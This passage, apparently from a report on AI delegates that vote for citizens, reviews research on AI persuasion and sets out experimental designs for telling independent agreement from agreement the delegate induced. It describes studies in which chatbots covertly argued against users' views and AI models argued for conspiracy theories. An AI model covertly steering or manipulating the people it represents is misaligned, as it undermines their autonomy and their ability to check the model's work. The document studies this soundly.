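Suppose 60 of 100 delegates vote as their citizens would have, and citizens notice the 40 mistakes about as often as people in these experiments noticed reversed answers. At the Swedish voters' rate of 22%, citizens would correct about nine mistakes, and the platform would count the other 91 votes as approved. At the 50% rate in the second experiment by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, they would correct 20, leaving 80 approvals. Corrections are not fully reliable either, since people in the online experiment in Argentina also changed about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered.

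Citizens might do better than the participants in these experiments, because they know a machine has guessed their view and can be suspicious of the guess. They might also do worse, because the participants had answered the same question minutes earlier, while a citizen may never have answered it.

An approval doesn't show that the citizen has changed their mind, either. In experiments by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, when people accepted a false rating, more than half the time their rating a week later was no longer on the false side. Some citizens will therefore approve a mistaken vote that matches neither their original view nor their later one.

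But people who prefer a delegate's words may be right that those words express their view better. Most people are not practised writers, so someone with a clear opinion may write a muddled paragraph about it, then recognize the opinion at once when a model states it well. This seems to have happened to the man in Fell's energy study who realized that he objected only to other people's companies controlling his appliances. If so, a platform that trusted only what citizens wrote unaided would represent articulate people better than everyone else.

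The results from Röttger and colleagues are compatible with this for the content of an opinion, but less so for its strength. A model can explain someone's reasons more clearly than they did and still make them sound more certain than they are. In a yes-or-no vote, the exaggeration may do no harm if the delegate picks the side the person supports. It matters more on a platform like Habermolt, where a citizen who is mildly in favour might accept a compromise that her delegate would reject because it overstates her support.

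The study can't show how often the AI paragraph expressed a view the writer already held and how often it supplied a new one, because the paper doesn't report whether writers' agreement with the proposals changed after they read the AI paragraph. Each writer had rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before seeing any AI text. Asking for the same rating again at the end, and comparing the change with that of people who had seen no AI paragraph, would have helped separate the two cases.

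## How far do an AI's explanations move opinion, and does the change last?

Maria's email reports the vote and gives a reason for it. It mentions unpunished fraud but leaves out her objection to employers reading private messages. Most explanations of a vote are one-sided in this way because they account for the delegate's choice.

Two large studies from 2026 measured how much people change their views when an AI system argues one side of a question. In one study, a single conversation changed people's views more than champion debaters could, but eight weeks of covert argument in the other study hardly changed them.

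### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who argue competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, instructed to persuade by giving information.

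The conditions favored the human persuaders. The debaters chose the ten positions that everyone argued for, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
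| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | Written instructions | About 13 points |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Some would have changed sides anyway, so the true adoption rate was below 48%. If the adoption rate for delegates were 48%, a match rate of 60% would rise to 79%.

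The arguments also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

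### What makes the arguments persuasive

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Because speed, length and the number of claims changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

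In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of facts more directly. They asked 1,290 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI system, and then rate their confidence again. Confidence fell by an average of 10.9 points when the system argued from evidence, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

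Other changes to the conversation made no detectable difference. Confidence fell by 13.8 points when the replies were half as long, by 9.1 when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI system would try to change people's minds, and by 11.6 when the system's instructions were to inform people rather than persuade them. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half the original effect, so these versions may not be equally persuasive. Still, nothing suggests that a delegate would lose its influence merely because its developers told it to explain rather than persuade.

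Two other studies had different results on how much a model influences opinion when it isn't trying to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side clearly moved people's views, while informative conversations had no detectable effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI system shifted opinions even when it had no explicit instructions to persuade. One possible explanation is that information moves people when most of it supports the same side. The AI system in *Just the Facts* still gave counterarguments when its task was only to inform, whereas an ordinary conversation about politics may cover both sides. An explanation of a delegate's vote would usually support one side.

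The choice of language model also affects how far opinion moves. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A platform's match rate could therefore rise after a switch to a more persuasive model, even if the new model predicted citizens' views no better.

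Developers could also train a model to persuade if they had records of which arguments worked. This is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues have not released most of their transcripts. A delegate platform that stores its explanations alongside citizens' later answers would have similar data.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid to focus on it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in something closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

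Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Fading could explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old by then. But Velez and colleagues emphasize that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation, so experiments that arrange one probably overstate the danger to democracy.

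*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. AI systems do very well at getting people to accept a message when researchers make sure they receive it. This may be why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had comparable effects outside experiments.

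A delegate has a better opportunity to persuade than the covert chatbot, because it can write to its citizen about every vote, and she has some reason to read about a vote cast in her name. But she may not open the email, and Habermolt's users seldom return to look at what their delegates have done. If 30% of citizens read the explanation and it won over 21% of the dissenters among them, the match rate would rise from 60% to 62.5% across all citizens, but to 68.4% among readers. If the people who open the emails are also the ones who answer the platform's questions, the platform will report a figure close to 68.4%.

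### How much remains after weeks or months

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on political opinions remained a month after the conversations with AI. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), conversations with an AI system reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effects persisted for a month.

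In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation.

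Hackenburg and colleagues found that 15% of the change was left after six months, which suggests that most of it disappears early and a small part lasts. If 60% of the remaining change disappeared every month, less than 1% would remain by then. The inference is only rough, because the one-month figures come from different people and models.

Conversations can also make people less sure of a view without changing which side they take. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, AI systems tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' existing beliefs. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. If delegates' explanations work the same way, they will unsettle citizens who disagree more than they reassure those who agree. Much of this effect would not show up in a match rate, and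 neither would the doubt that the legislators' short letters created among opponents.

A delegate's explanation could keep affecting its votes after the person's opinion has changed back. Suppose Maria says yes soon after reading the email, and the platform adds her answer to her delegate's memory. Three months later she has drifted back towards no, but the delegate still votes yes because its memory contains her earlier answer. So the explanation could make the delegate represent her less faithfully in the long run.

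Alternatively, the argument's effect may not fade, because each related vote brings another email, perhaps with the same line about unpunished fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effects of earlier ones. The eight weeks of covert argument had little total effect, but that result may not apply when a citizen knowingly reads the same reason every few weeks.

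### What a delegate's email might do

None of these experiments involved a delegate, so any estimate of a delegate's effect is an inference. Most participants also had a conversation, whereas Maria reads a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, so the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

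Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested single messages in a second experiment with 903 people. A single message tailored to a participant's conspiracy theory lowered confidence in it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something unrelated. Of the people who had considered their theory more likely true than false, 16.8% considered it more likely false after reading the message, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated conversation.

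The difference suggests an adoption rate of about 15%, which would raise a match rate of 60% to about 66%. If about 40% of that increase lasted a month, the match rate would be about 62%. A delegate's real figures could be higher, because these people had strong beliefs, averaging about 81 out of 100, while Maria had never thought about her question. They could also be lower, because evidence clearly contradicts many conspiracy theories, and no comparable evidence could show Maria that AI assistants should report fraud.

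A delegate's explanation also presents the position as following from the citizen's own values, which most of these messages did not do. The closest evidence comes from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which 336 people decided how to change US defence spending while talking to a chatbot. Chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values changed people's choices more than a neutral chatbot did. But when those values did not match the participant's own, some participants became more attached to their original choice.

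This suggests that citizens may resist a delegate that misunderstands their values, but would have less protection from one that gets their values right and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Maria really is angry about fraud, so nothing in the email would seem foreign to her, even if she would have voted no that morning.

Appealing to people's values may add little on some questions. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had AI systems discuss claims of election fraud with Republicans who believed them. Conversations tailored to participants' values and conversations tailored to the information they cited both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. But whether someone rigged an election is a factual question, and values could matter more for questions about what an AI assistant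 should do.

Citizens may also be less guarded with a delegate than with other AI systems. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found in an experiment with 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had heard that it was biased against their party. A citizen would have little reason to suspect her own delegate of such bias. It's unknown whether she would find it more persuasive than a neutral source.

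Knowing that an AI wrote an explanation probably won't make people more sceptical of it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI system or by a human expert.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

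Explanations can help citizens catch a delegate's mistakes only if the reasons for a mistaken vote sound less convincing than the reasons for a correct one. The results from the students who received wrong advice on science and logic questions are discouraging, because far more of them gave up a correct answer when the AI system could argue for the wrong one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. These conversations could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing the true side. People who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against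 it.

Arguments against the theories did have some advantages. They produced more of the very large changes in belief and strongly influenced the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments in favour had little effect on the posts. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs.

Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were also poor at recognizing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

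When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told AI models to provide only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The same instruction from developers could stop a delegate from supporting its vote with an invented statistic about fraud.

It would not help with Maria's email, because everything in it is true. If her delegate had voted no, it could have sent an equally accurate email about her objection to people reading private messages. The reason Maria gets to inspect therefore depends on which way her delegate happened to vote, although one might argue that being moved by accurate reasons is simply learning. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) supports that argument by distinguishing persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

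## Which tests can separate independent agreement from agreement the delegate produced?

Once Maria has read the email, nobody can observe whether she would have said yes without it, but a platform that plans ahead can estimate how often exposure produces agreement. It can ask citizens for their view before they see the delegate's vote, keep the vote from some of them, vary the position it shows, ask again later, or ask people how they reached their view. Only the tests that assign people at random can measure the adoption rate. The others help show who changed their answer and whether the change lasts.

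### Asking citizens before they see the vote

A platform can record a citizen's answer before exposure and repeat the question afterwards. If Maria says no on the morning of the vote and yes a month later, the two records show that her answer changed. No other test tracks the same person's answers over time. The Stanford class surveyed students before they had delegates, but nobody repeated the questions. Habermolt collects something similar when a user sends the delegate to a particular discussion, because the delegate first interviews the user about the topic. But Low and colleagues also let delegates join discussions on their own whenever they judge their memory sufficient, and then there may be no earlier answer to compare.

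People answer inconsistently, so a citizen's answer can change to match the delegate's without the delegate having caused the change. Suppose delegates match 60 of 100 citizens at first. A month later, even if nobody has seen a vote, eight of the 40 who disagreed might agree, while eight of the 60 who agreed might not. The match rate stays at 60%, but a platform that counted only the dissenters who now agree would report an adoption rate of 20%, when the true rate is zero. The platform therefore also needs some citizens who answer twice without seeing a vote.

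Many people will have no view on a new question, and the platform should let them say so. Otherwise it will record some guesses as opinions. Even with that option, the question may lead Maria to think about fraud reporting for the first time, and she may stick to the answer she gives. The delegate would then influence her less than it influences citizens who weren't asked first, so the test would underestimate the delegate's usual effect.

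Survey researchers disagree slightly about how much asking for people's opinions beforehand changes an experiment's results. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found in six studies that experiments tended to give the same results whether or not researchers asked first. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments with 13,163 American adults, asking each person for their opinion only afterwards in two experiments chosen at random. Asking first reduced the measured effects by about 20% on average, with a plausible range of 12% to 28%.

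One of their experiments resembles a delegate's email because some participants learned where the two parties stood on importing prescription drugs. Asking for participants' views first reduced the effect of this information by 25%, 30% and 56% in three samples, though only the largest reduction was statistically significant. At the average reduction of 20%, a true adoption rate of 30% would look like 24%. The bias could be larger on a question as new as Maria's, where people may form their opinion while answering for the first time. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most experiments because it cut the standard error by about half.

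They also found that the number of other questions between the two answers made little difference. But people gave both answers within one short survey, so it's unclear what would happen if a platform asked Maria twice, a month apart. The wording of the first question also matters. In an experiment with 119 undergraduates, *Pretesting as determinant of attitude change in evaluation research* (1979) found that a first questionnaire containing mostly negative statements about a teaching method distorted the later results.

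A platform can measure the effect of asking citizens first by randomly dividing them into four groups, in what researchers call a Solomon four-group design. This design measures the effect of the treatment, the effect of the first question, and whether the two interact (DocMcKee, *Solomon four-group design*). The match rates in this table are invented.

| | Did not see the vote | Saw the vote | Adoption rate |
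|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked first | 60% | 72% | 30% |
| Asked first | 60% | 66% | 15% |

Here, the first question does not change the match rate by itself, since both groups that never saw the vote are at 60%, but it does halve the adoption rate, perhaps because people defend the answer they have already given. A platform with only the bottom row of data would conclude that its delegates influence people half as much as they normally do.

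If each citizen answers one question, the design would need about 2,000 citizens per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table. To detect a 20% reduction in the effect, it would need about 12,000 per group. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers.

### Keeping the vote from some citizens

To measure the adoption rate without asking anyone twice, a platform can choose some citizens at random and ask for their view before they have seen their delegate's vote. The others see the vote first, as Maria did. Because chance decided who saw it, the two groups would have had about the same match rate without exposure. The withheld group's match rate therefore estimates M, and the formula from the second section gives the adoption rate:

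a = (M′ − M)/(1 − M) = (72 − 60)/40 = 30%.

Both groups should answer at the same time. If newspapers report a huge fraud that month, more citizens in both groups will want AI assistants to report fraud. The match rate may then rise in both groups, but comparing them separates the effect of the news from the effect of the platform's emails. The comparison also accounts for ordinary changes of mind.

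The number of citizens required depends mainly on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [M(1 − M) + M′(1 − M′)]/(M′ − M)²

people who answer one question each. That is about 240 per group to distinguish 60% from 72%, and about 4,100 per group to distinguish 60% from 63%.

Detecting an effect takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. With 240 people per group and match rates of 60% and 72%, the estimated adoption rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 46%. Narrowing that interval to within five percentage points of the estimate would take about 3,000 people per group.

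Unopened emails further increase the number of people the test needs. If only 30% of citizens read about the vote, a 12-point effect on readers becomes a 3.6-point difference between the groups, and each group needs about 2,900 people. A platform could reduce that number by sending the withheld group an email with the same subject line but no vote in it, then comparing only the people in each group who opened their email. Broockman and Butler's control letter served a similar purpose.

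The two match rates show how many citizens the delegate persuaded, but not which ones. Of the 72 in every 100 who agree after exposure, 60 would have agreed anyway, so each of the 72 has a one-in-six chance of being someone the delegate persuaded. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* notes the same limit for survey experiments in general.

Even the 30% figure assumes that nobody moves away from the delegate's position. The match rates would be the same if all 40 dissenters adopted the position and 28 of the 60 who would have agreed anyway abandoned it. That is very unlikely, but if just 3 of the 60 abandoned it, the adoption rate would be 37.5%. If some people may have moved away, the test shows only that the adoption rate is at least 30%, apart from sampling error. Recording some citizens' answers beforehand would help to detect movement in both directions.

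The comparison also fails if the withheld group learns what its delegates said, for instance from published results. It becomes unreliable if seeing a delegate's vote affects who answers, because citizens who are annoyed by the vote may stop responding, and no one in the withheld group would drop out for that reason.

### Why a platform must withhold by person as well as by question

An easier test would show each citizen some of their delegate's votes and hide others. Each person would then serve as their own comparison, and nobody would have to go weeks without hearing from their delegate.

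Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, did this with films on MovieLens. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film the site could recommend, one they would only ask about, and one they would leave alone. The questions showed the film's title and poster but no prediction. Users said what rating they expected to give and how certain they were, and the researchers repeated some of the questions after the site had recommended the film. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over six months in 2021.

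The design measures the effect of asking about a film separately from the effect of recommending it. Users watched 1.2% of the comparable films that the researchers neither asked about nor recommended. Asking about a film raised that rate by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted viewings, and recommending it added another 1.3 to 1.8 points. Asking Maria about fraud reporting could likewise make her read about it and form a view.

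Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) predicted in their research plan for *The Value of Recommender Systems* that recommendations would move users' expected ratings towards the site's predictions. On average, they found no significant movement. Users who had been least certain did move closer, but only by about a twentieth of a star. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because users persuaded to watch a film dropped out of this comparison. A row of recommended films is also easier to ignore than an email about one's own vote. The more useful result for delegates is that users' prior uncertainty helped predict who would move.

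Withholding by item works only if seeing one prediction doesn't affect answers about other items. Aridor and colleagues found no sign that recommending a film made users more certain about similar films, although watching one seemed to. Delegates could easily affect answers about other items, as when the email about fraud influences Maria's later answer about the bank's AI system.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that when people in such a design receive two treatments in either order, pooling the results gives the average effect only if the effects carried over from the first period are, on average, equal in both orders. With delegates, these effects are probably unequal, because a citizen who doesn't see a vote in the first period has no influence to carry into the second.

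Suppose half the citizens see their delegate's vote on fraud reporting but not its later vote on the bank, and the other half see only the bank vote. Citizens who see a vote match it 72% of the time. Those who don't see the fraud vote match it 60% of the time, but those who don't see the bank vote match it 66% of the time, because many of them have adopted the delegate's position on fraud. The average for hidden votes is therefore 63%, which makes the estimated adoption rate 9/37, or 24%, when it should be 30%.

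A platform can measure this carry-over with three groups: one sees no votes during the test, one sees all of them, and one sees a random half. If citizens in the mixed group match 66% of the votes they haven't seen, and citizens who see none match 60% on the same questions, the votes the mixed group saw earlier account for the difference. The platform should score all three groups against delegates whose memories it froze at the start. Otherwise, a higher match rate could mean either that citizens had changed their views or that delegates had learned more about them.

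Citizens who don't see their delegate's votes can't correct them, so the test is easier to justify with volunteers and practice votes than in a binding ballot.

### Can a platform correct the data afterwards?

If a platform has shown every citizen every vote, its operators might hope to calculate the influence and remove it. Researchers have tried this with recommender systems, whose data mix users' tastes with the effects of earlier recommendations.

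Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from the equation

R_obs = R_true + R_recom,

where R_obs is the table of observed ratings, R_true contains the ratings that reflect users' own preferences, and R_recom is the recommender's contribution. They say that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions, because any single rating could belong to either. They assume, among other things, that recommendations follow a simple rule and that their influence never becomes dominant. They can then break the table into patterns of shared taste, each with a strength σ, and correct each one:

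σ_true = [√(1 + 4ασ_obs²) − 1]/(2ασ_obs).

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the assumed strength of the feedback. At α = 1, the correction reduces a pattern of strength 1 to 0.62, but a pattern of strength 0.2 only to 0.19. It shrinks strong patterns most, whatever caused them, so if most citizens are angry about fraud for their own reasons, the formula will attribute part of that anger to the delegates.

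The method may still help find platforms that need a closer look. Its score for a recommender's influence was 0.15 in a music experiment with strong feedback and 0.11 in a version with weak feedback. The score can't show that Maria, or any particular share of citizens, would have answered differently.

A recommender affects which films people watch and rate, so it learns from a skewed sample. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct for this by weighting each rating according to how likely the system was to recommend that film. Their method improved recommendations in simulations, but it treats users' true preferences as fixed. Applied to delegates, it could correct for which questions citizens answer, but not for changes in their opinions.

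Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, allow for changing preferences. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compare this with how they would develop under random recommendations. The method worked well with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers knew. But a random recommender is a poor stand-in for having no delegate, because a delegate that voted at random would still tell Maria what she supposedly thinks.

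*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) separates taste from influence most convincingly. It models the choices of two million Netflix users to explain why someone who is recommended a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of the difference came from the person's existing inclination to watch the title, and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The other 42% came from Netflix recommending titles to the people most influenced by a recommendation.

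The model assumes that, among users with the same recorded history, differences in what Netflix showed them are effectively random. Zielnicki and colleagues could check the model because Netflix had also run an experiment that randomly changed recommendations. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. Without such an experiment, a delegate platform would have no comparable check on its own model.

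Delegates provide some randomness, because a language model can give different answers when it runs twice on the same memory. If the platform ran Maria's delegate 20 times and it voted yes 11 times, chance largely decided which vote she saw. The platform could compare citizens whose delegates were equally likely to vote yes but happened to vote differently. This would work only for questions on which a delegate's vote varies between runs, though these may also be the ones on which citizens are easiest to influence.

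### Showing a position the delegate did not choose

A platform can create this variation deliberately. Volunteers agree to a few weeks in which some of the positions they see will not be their delegate's best guess and none of the votes will count. For each question, the platform randomly shows a volunteer either the delegate's real position or the opposite one. Afterwards, the researchers tell the volunteers which positions were real.

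Suppose again that 60% of citizens would agree with their delegate without seeing its position, and that 30% of those who would otherwise disagree adopt a position when they see it. Among volunteers who see the delegate's real position, 72% will agree with it. Among those who see the opposite position, 58% will agree with that, because 40% would have held it anyway and 30% of the remaining 60% adopt it.

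If the positions had no influence, the two figures would be 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. Here they add up to 130%, and the extra 30 points are the adoption rate. If some people also move away from the position they see, the extra points equal the adoption rate minus the share who move away. The calculation works only if everyone answers yes or no and people adopt real and opposite positions at the same rate.

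This test needs no withheld group and far fewer people than withholding does, because exposure raises agreement in both groups. About 40 volunteers per group would be enough to detect an adoption rate of 30%. Detecting a rate of 7.5%, which would raise a match rate from 60% to 63%, would require about 670 per group, compared with 4,100 for withholding.

Adding a withheld group would show whether people adopt both kinds of position equally. Suppose the withheld group matches 60% of the real votes, while 72% of people agree with the real position when they see it and only 40% agree with the opposite one. Only the delegates' real positions would then be changing people's answers. This would suggest that people respond to something that fits them rather than accepting whatever their delegate says. For a fair comparison, both emails need equally good reasons, so Maria's opposite email should mention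 her objection to employers reading private messages.

Fell suggests that people may also accept a delegate's statement because of the Barnum effect, the tendency to see a vague description as a good fit for oneself because it claims to be personal. A platform could test for this by showing some volunteers a statement that a stranger's delegate wrote. If Maria finds that statement as accurate as her own delegate's, her approval is weak evidence that her delegate represents her well.

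Adomavicius and colleagues used the same principle in their film and joke experiments when they raised or lowered predicted ratings. In a later study, they measured "rating drift", the difference between a user's rating and the system's actual prediction, to compare people and items with different predicted ratings. A delegate platform could use the same measure for answers on a scale.

Consent is the main difficulty. Volunteers who know that some positions are false will probably trust all of them less, so the test may underestimate the adoption rate in normal use. Explaining the experiment afterwards might not fully undo its effects, so the researchers should then ask the volunteers for their views again and keep the false positions out of the delegates' memories.

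### Asking again later, and after the opposing case

A platform can test how durable a view is by repeating the question weeks later without mentioning the delegate, or by showing citizens the best case against the delegate's position and then asking again. Independent opinions also change, so the platform has to run the same tests on the withheld group.

Suppose exposure raises the match rate from 60% to 72%, and 40% of the increase lasts for a month, similar to what some studies found after political conversations with AI. After a month, the match rate would be 64.8% in the exposed group and 60% in the withheld group. For every 100 people exposed, about five of the 12 who adopted the position would still hold it, assuming the email changed nobody else's mind. A platform would need about 1,600 people per group to detect the remaining difference, not counting those who don't answer the second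 time.

Showing both groups the opposing case makes it possible to compare how well independent and induced agreement hold up. Suppose agreement then falls from 60% to 48% in the withheld group and from 72% to 54% in the exposed group. If people who would have agreed anyway react the same way in both groups, they account for 48 of the exposed group's remaining 54 points. The other six points come from people who adopted the delegate's position, down from 12 before. So 80% of independent agreement remained, but only 50% of induced agreement did.

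That calculation fails if the delegate's email gave people who already agreed new arguments for resisting the opposing case. The result also depends on who writes the opposing case. A persuasive AI system could talk many people out of an opinion they had held for years, which wouldn't show that the opinion had come from someone else. A reasonable choice for the opposing case is the email the delegate would have sent if it had voted the other way. For Maria, that email would be about private messages.

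If she then changed her answer to no, that would show that her yes had depended on hearing only one side, but not whether she would have said yes without the first email. If she still said yes, her view might be independent, or the first email might have convinced her completely.

### Asking people how sure they are and why

Asking Maria whether her delegate changed her mind is an unreliable test, because people are often unaware that their answers have changed. In three of their experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since earlier in the survey, only minutes before. Of those whose answers had changed, 39% described the change correctly, half said there had been none, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Some of those who reported no change may have been right, because an answer can vary when the underlying view does not, but participants'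 reports were still a poor guide to how their answers had changed.

Questions about the delegate have a similar problem. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare how their agent had behaved with how they would have behaved themselves. To answer, participants had to imagine what they would have said without the agent, after watching it speak for them.

Confidence after exposure is also hard to interpret. The Argentine participants were slightly less confident in altered answers, while people who could consult an AI system about film details became more confident but less accurate. Maria might therefore be unsure because she has accepted something that doesn't suit her, or confident only because her delegate sounded sure.

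Confidence *before* exposure is more useful, as the MovieLens users show. If a platform asks people how certain they are before they see a vote, it can estimate a separate adoption rate for those with no settled view. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to collect such information at scale by choosing which unseen films to ask each user about. A delegate platform would also have to choose what to ask each person, because asking every citizen about every question would defeat the purpose of having a delegate.

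The reasons people give may show the delegate's influence. In Fell's study, people explained their choices with details from their lives, such as a sick child who might not be able to get warm. Their agents more often cited general principles, such as choice and transparency. If people started to explain their choices in their delegates' terms after exposure to the delegates' reasoning, this would suggest that they had adopted some of it.

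A platform can't judge this from one person's answer. If Maria says that fraud too often goes unpunished, she may be repeating the email, which was based on what she had said earlier. Comparing groups is more informative. Suppose that among people who say yes, 20% of the withheld group and 50% of the exposed group mention unpunished fraud. The email would then have affected the reasons people give, perhaps even for many who would have said yes anyway.

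### What the tests could establish about Maria

The best estimate for Maria would combine an early question with randomly withholding the delegate's vote. Suppose the platform had asked for her view on the morning of the vote, and she had said she had none. It could then look at other citizens who had given the same answer and whose delegates had also voted yes. If 50% of those who aren't shown their delegate's vote later say yes, and 75% of those who are shown it do, then a third of the people who agree after seeing the vote do so because they saw it.

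Maria's agreement would then have about a one-in-three chance of being induced, twice the figure for citizens in general in the earlier example. This assumes that nobody moved away from yes and that the early question didn't change how people reacted to the email. Testing more citizens, however many, would not show whether her own agreement was induced.

| Test | What it can establish | What it assumes | How it can fail | What it would add in Maria's case |
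|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before exposure | Whether a particular citizen's answer changed | The first question neither creates a view nor fixes it | Many people have no view yet, and ordinary inconsistency looks like influence | Whether she had a view on the morning of the vote |
| Random withholding | The adoption rate in a group, if few people move away | The withheld group doesn't learn the votes, and exposure doesn't affect who answers | Small effects need thousands of people, and earlier votes can affect later answers | The chance that someone like her agrees because of the email |
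| Randomly varied position | Whether people also adopt positions that are not the delegate's best guess | People treat a varied position like a real one | Consent makes volunteers more suspicious | Whether people like her would accept a no as readily as a yes |
| Delay or opposing case | Whether induced agreement lasts as well as independent agreement | Both groups would otherwise react in the same way | A lasting view can be induced, and an independent one can fade | Whether she still says yes after reading the case about private messages |
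| Confidence and reasons | Who is open to influence, and which reasons spread | People can report their certainty and reasons accurately | People often don't notice that their answers have changed | How settled her view was, if the platform asked before the email |

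## When is a view taken from a delegate still the citizen's own?

Even if a platform could find out that Maria says yes to the fraud question only because of the email, it still couldn't tell whether the view is hers. People get most of their opinions from parents, newspapers, colleagues and friends, and we normally still consider those opinions their own. "No person is self-made", as John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) puts it, so deciding which views are a person's own requires deciding which influences are acceptable.

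There are at least four answers, and each has a different definition of agreement that is genuinely the citizen's own.

### The view she held before the email

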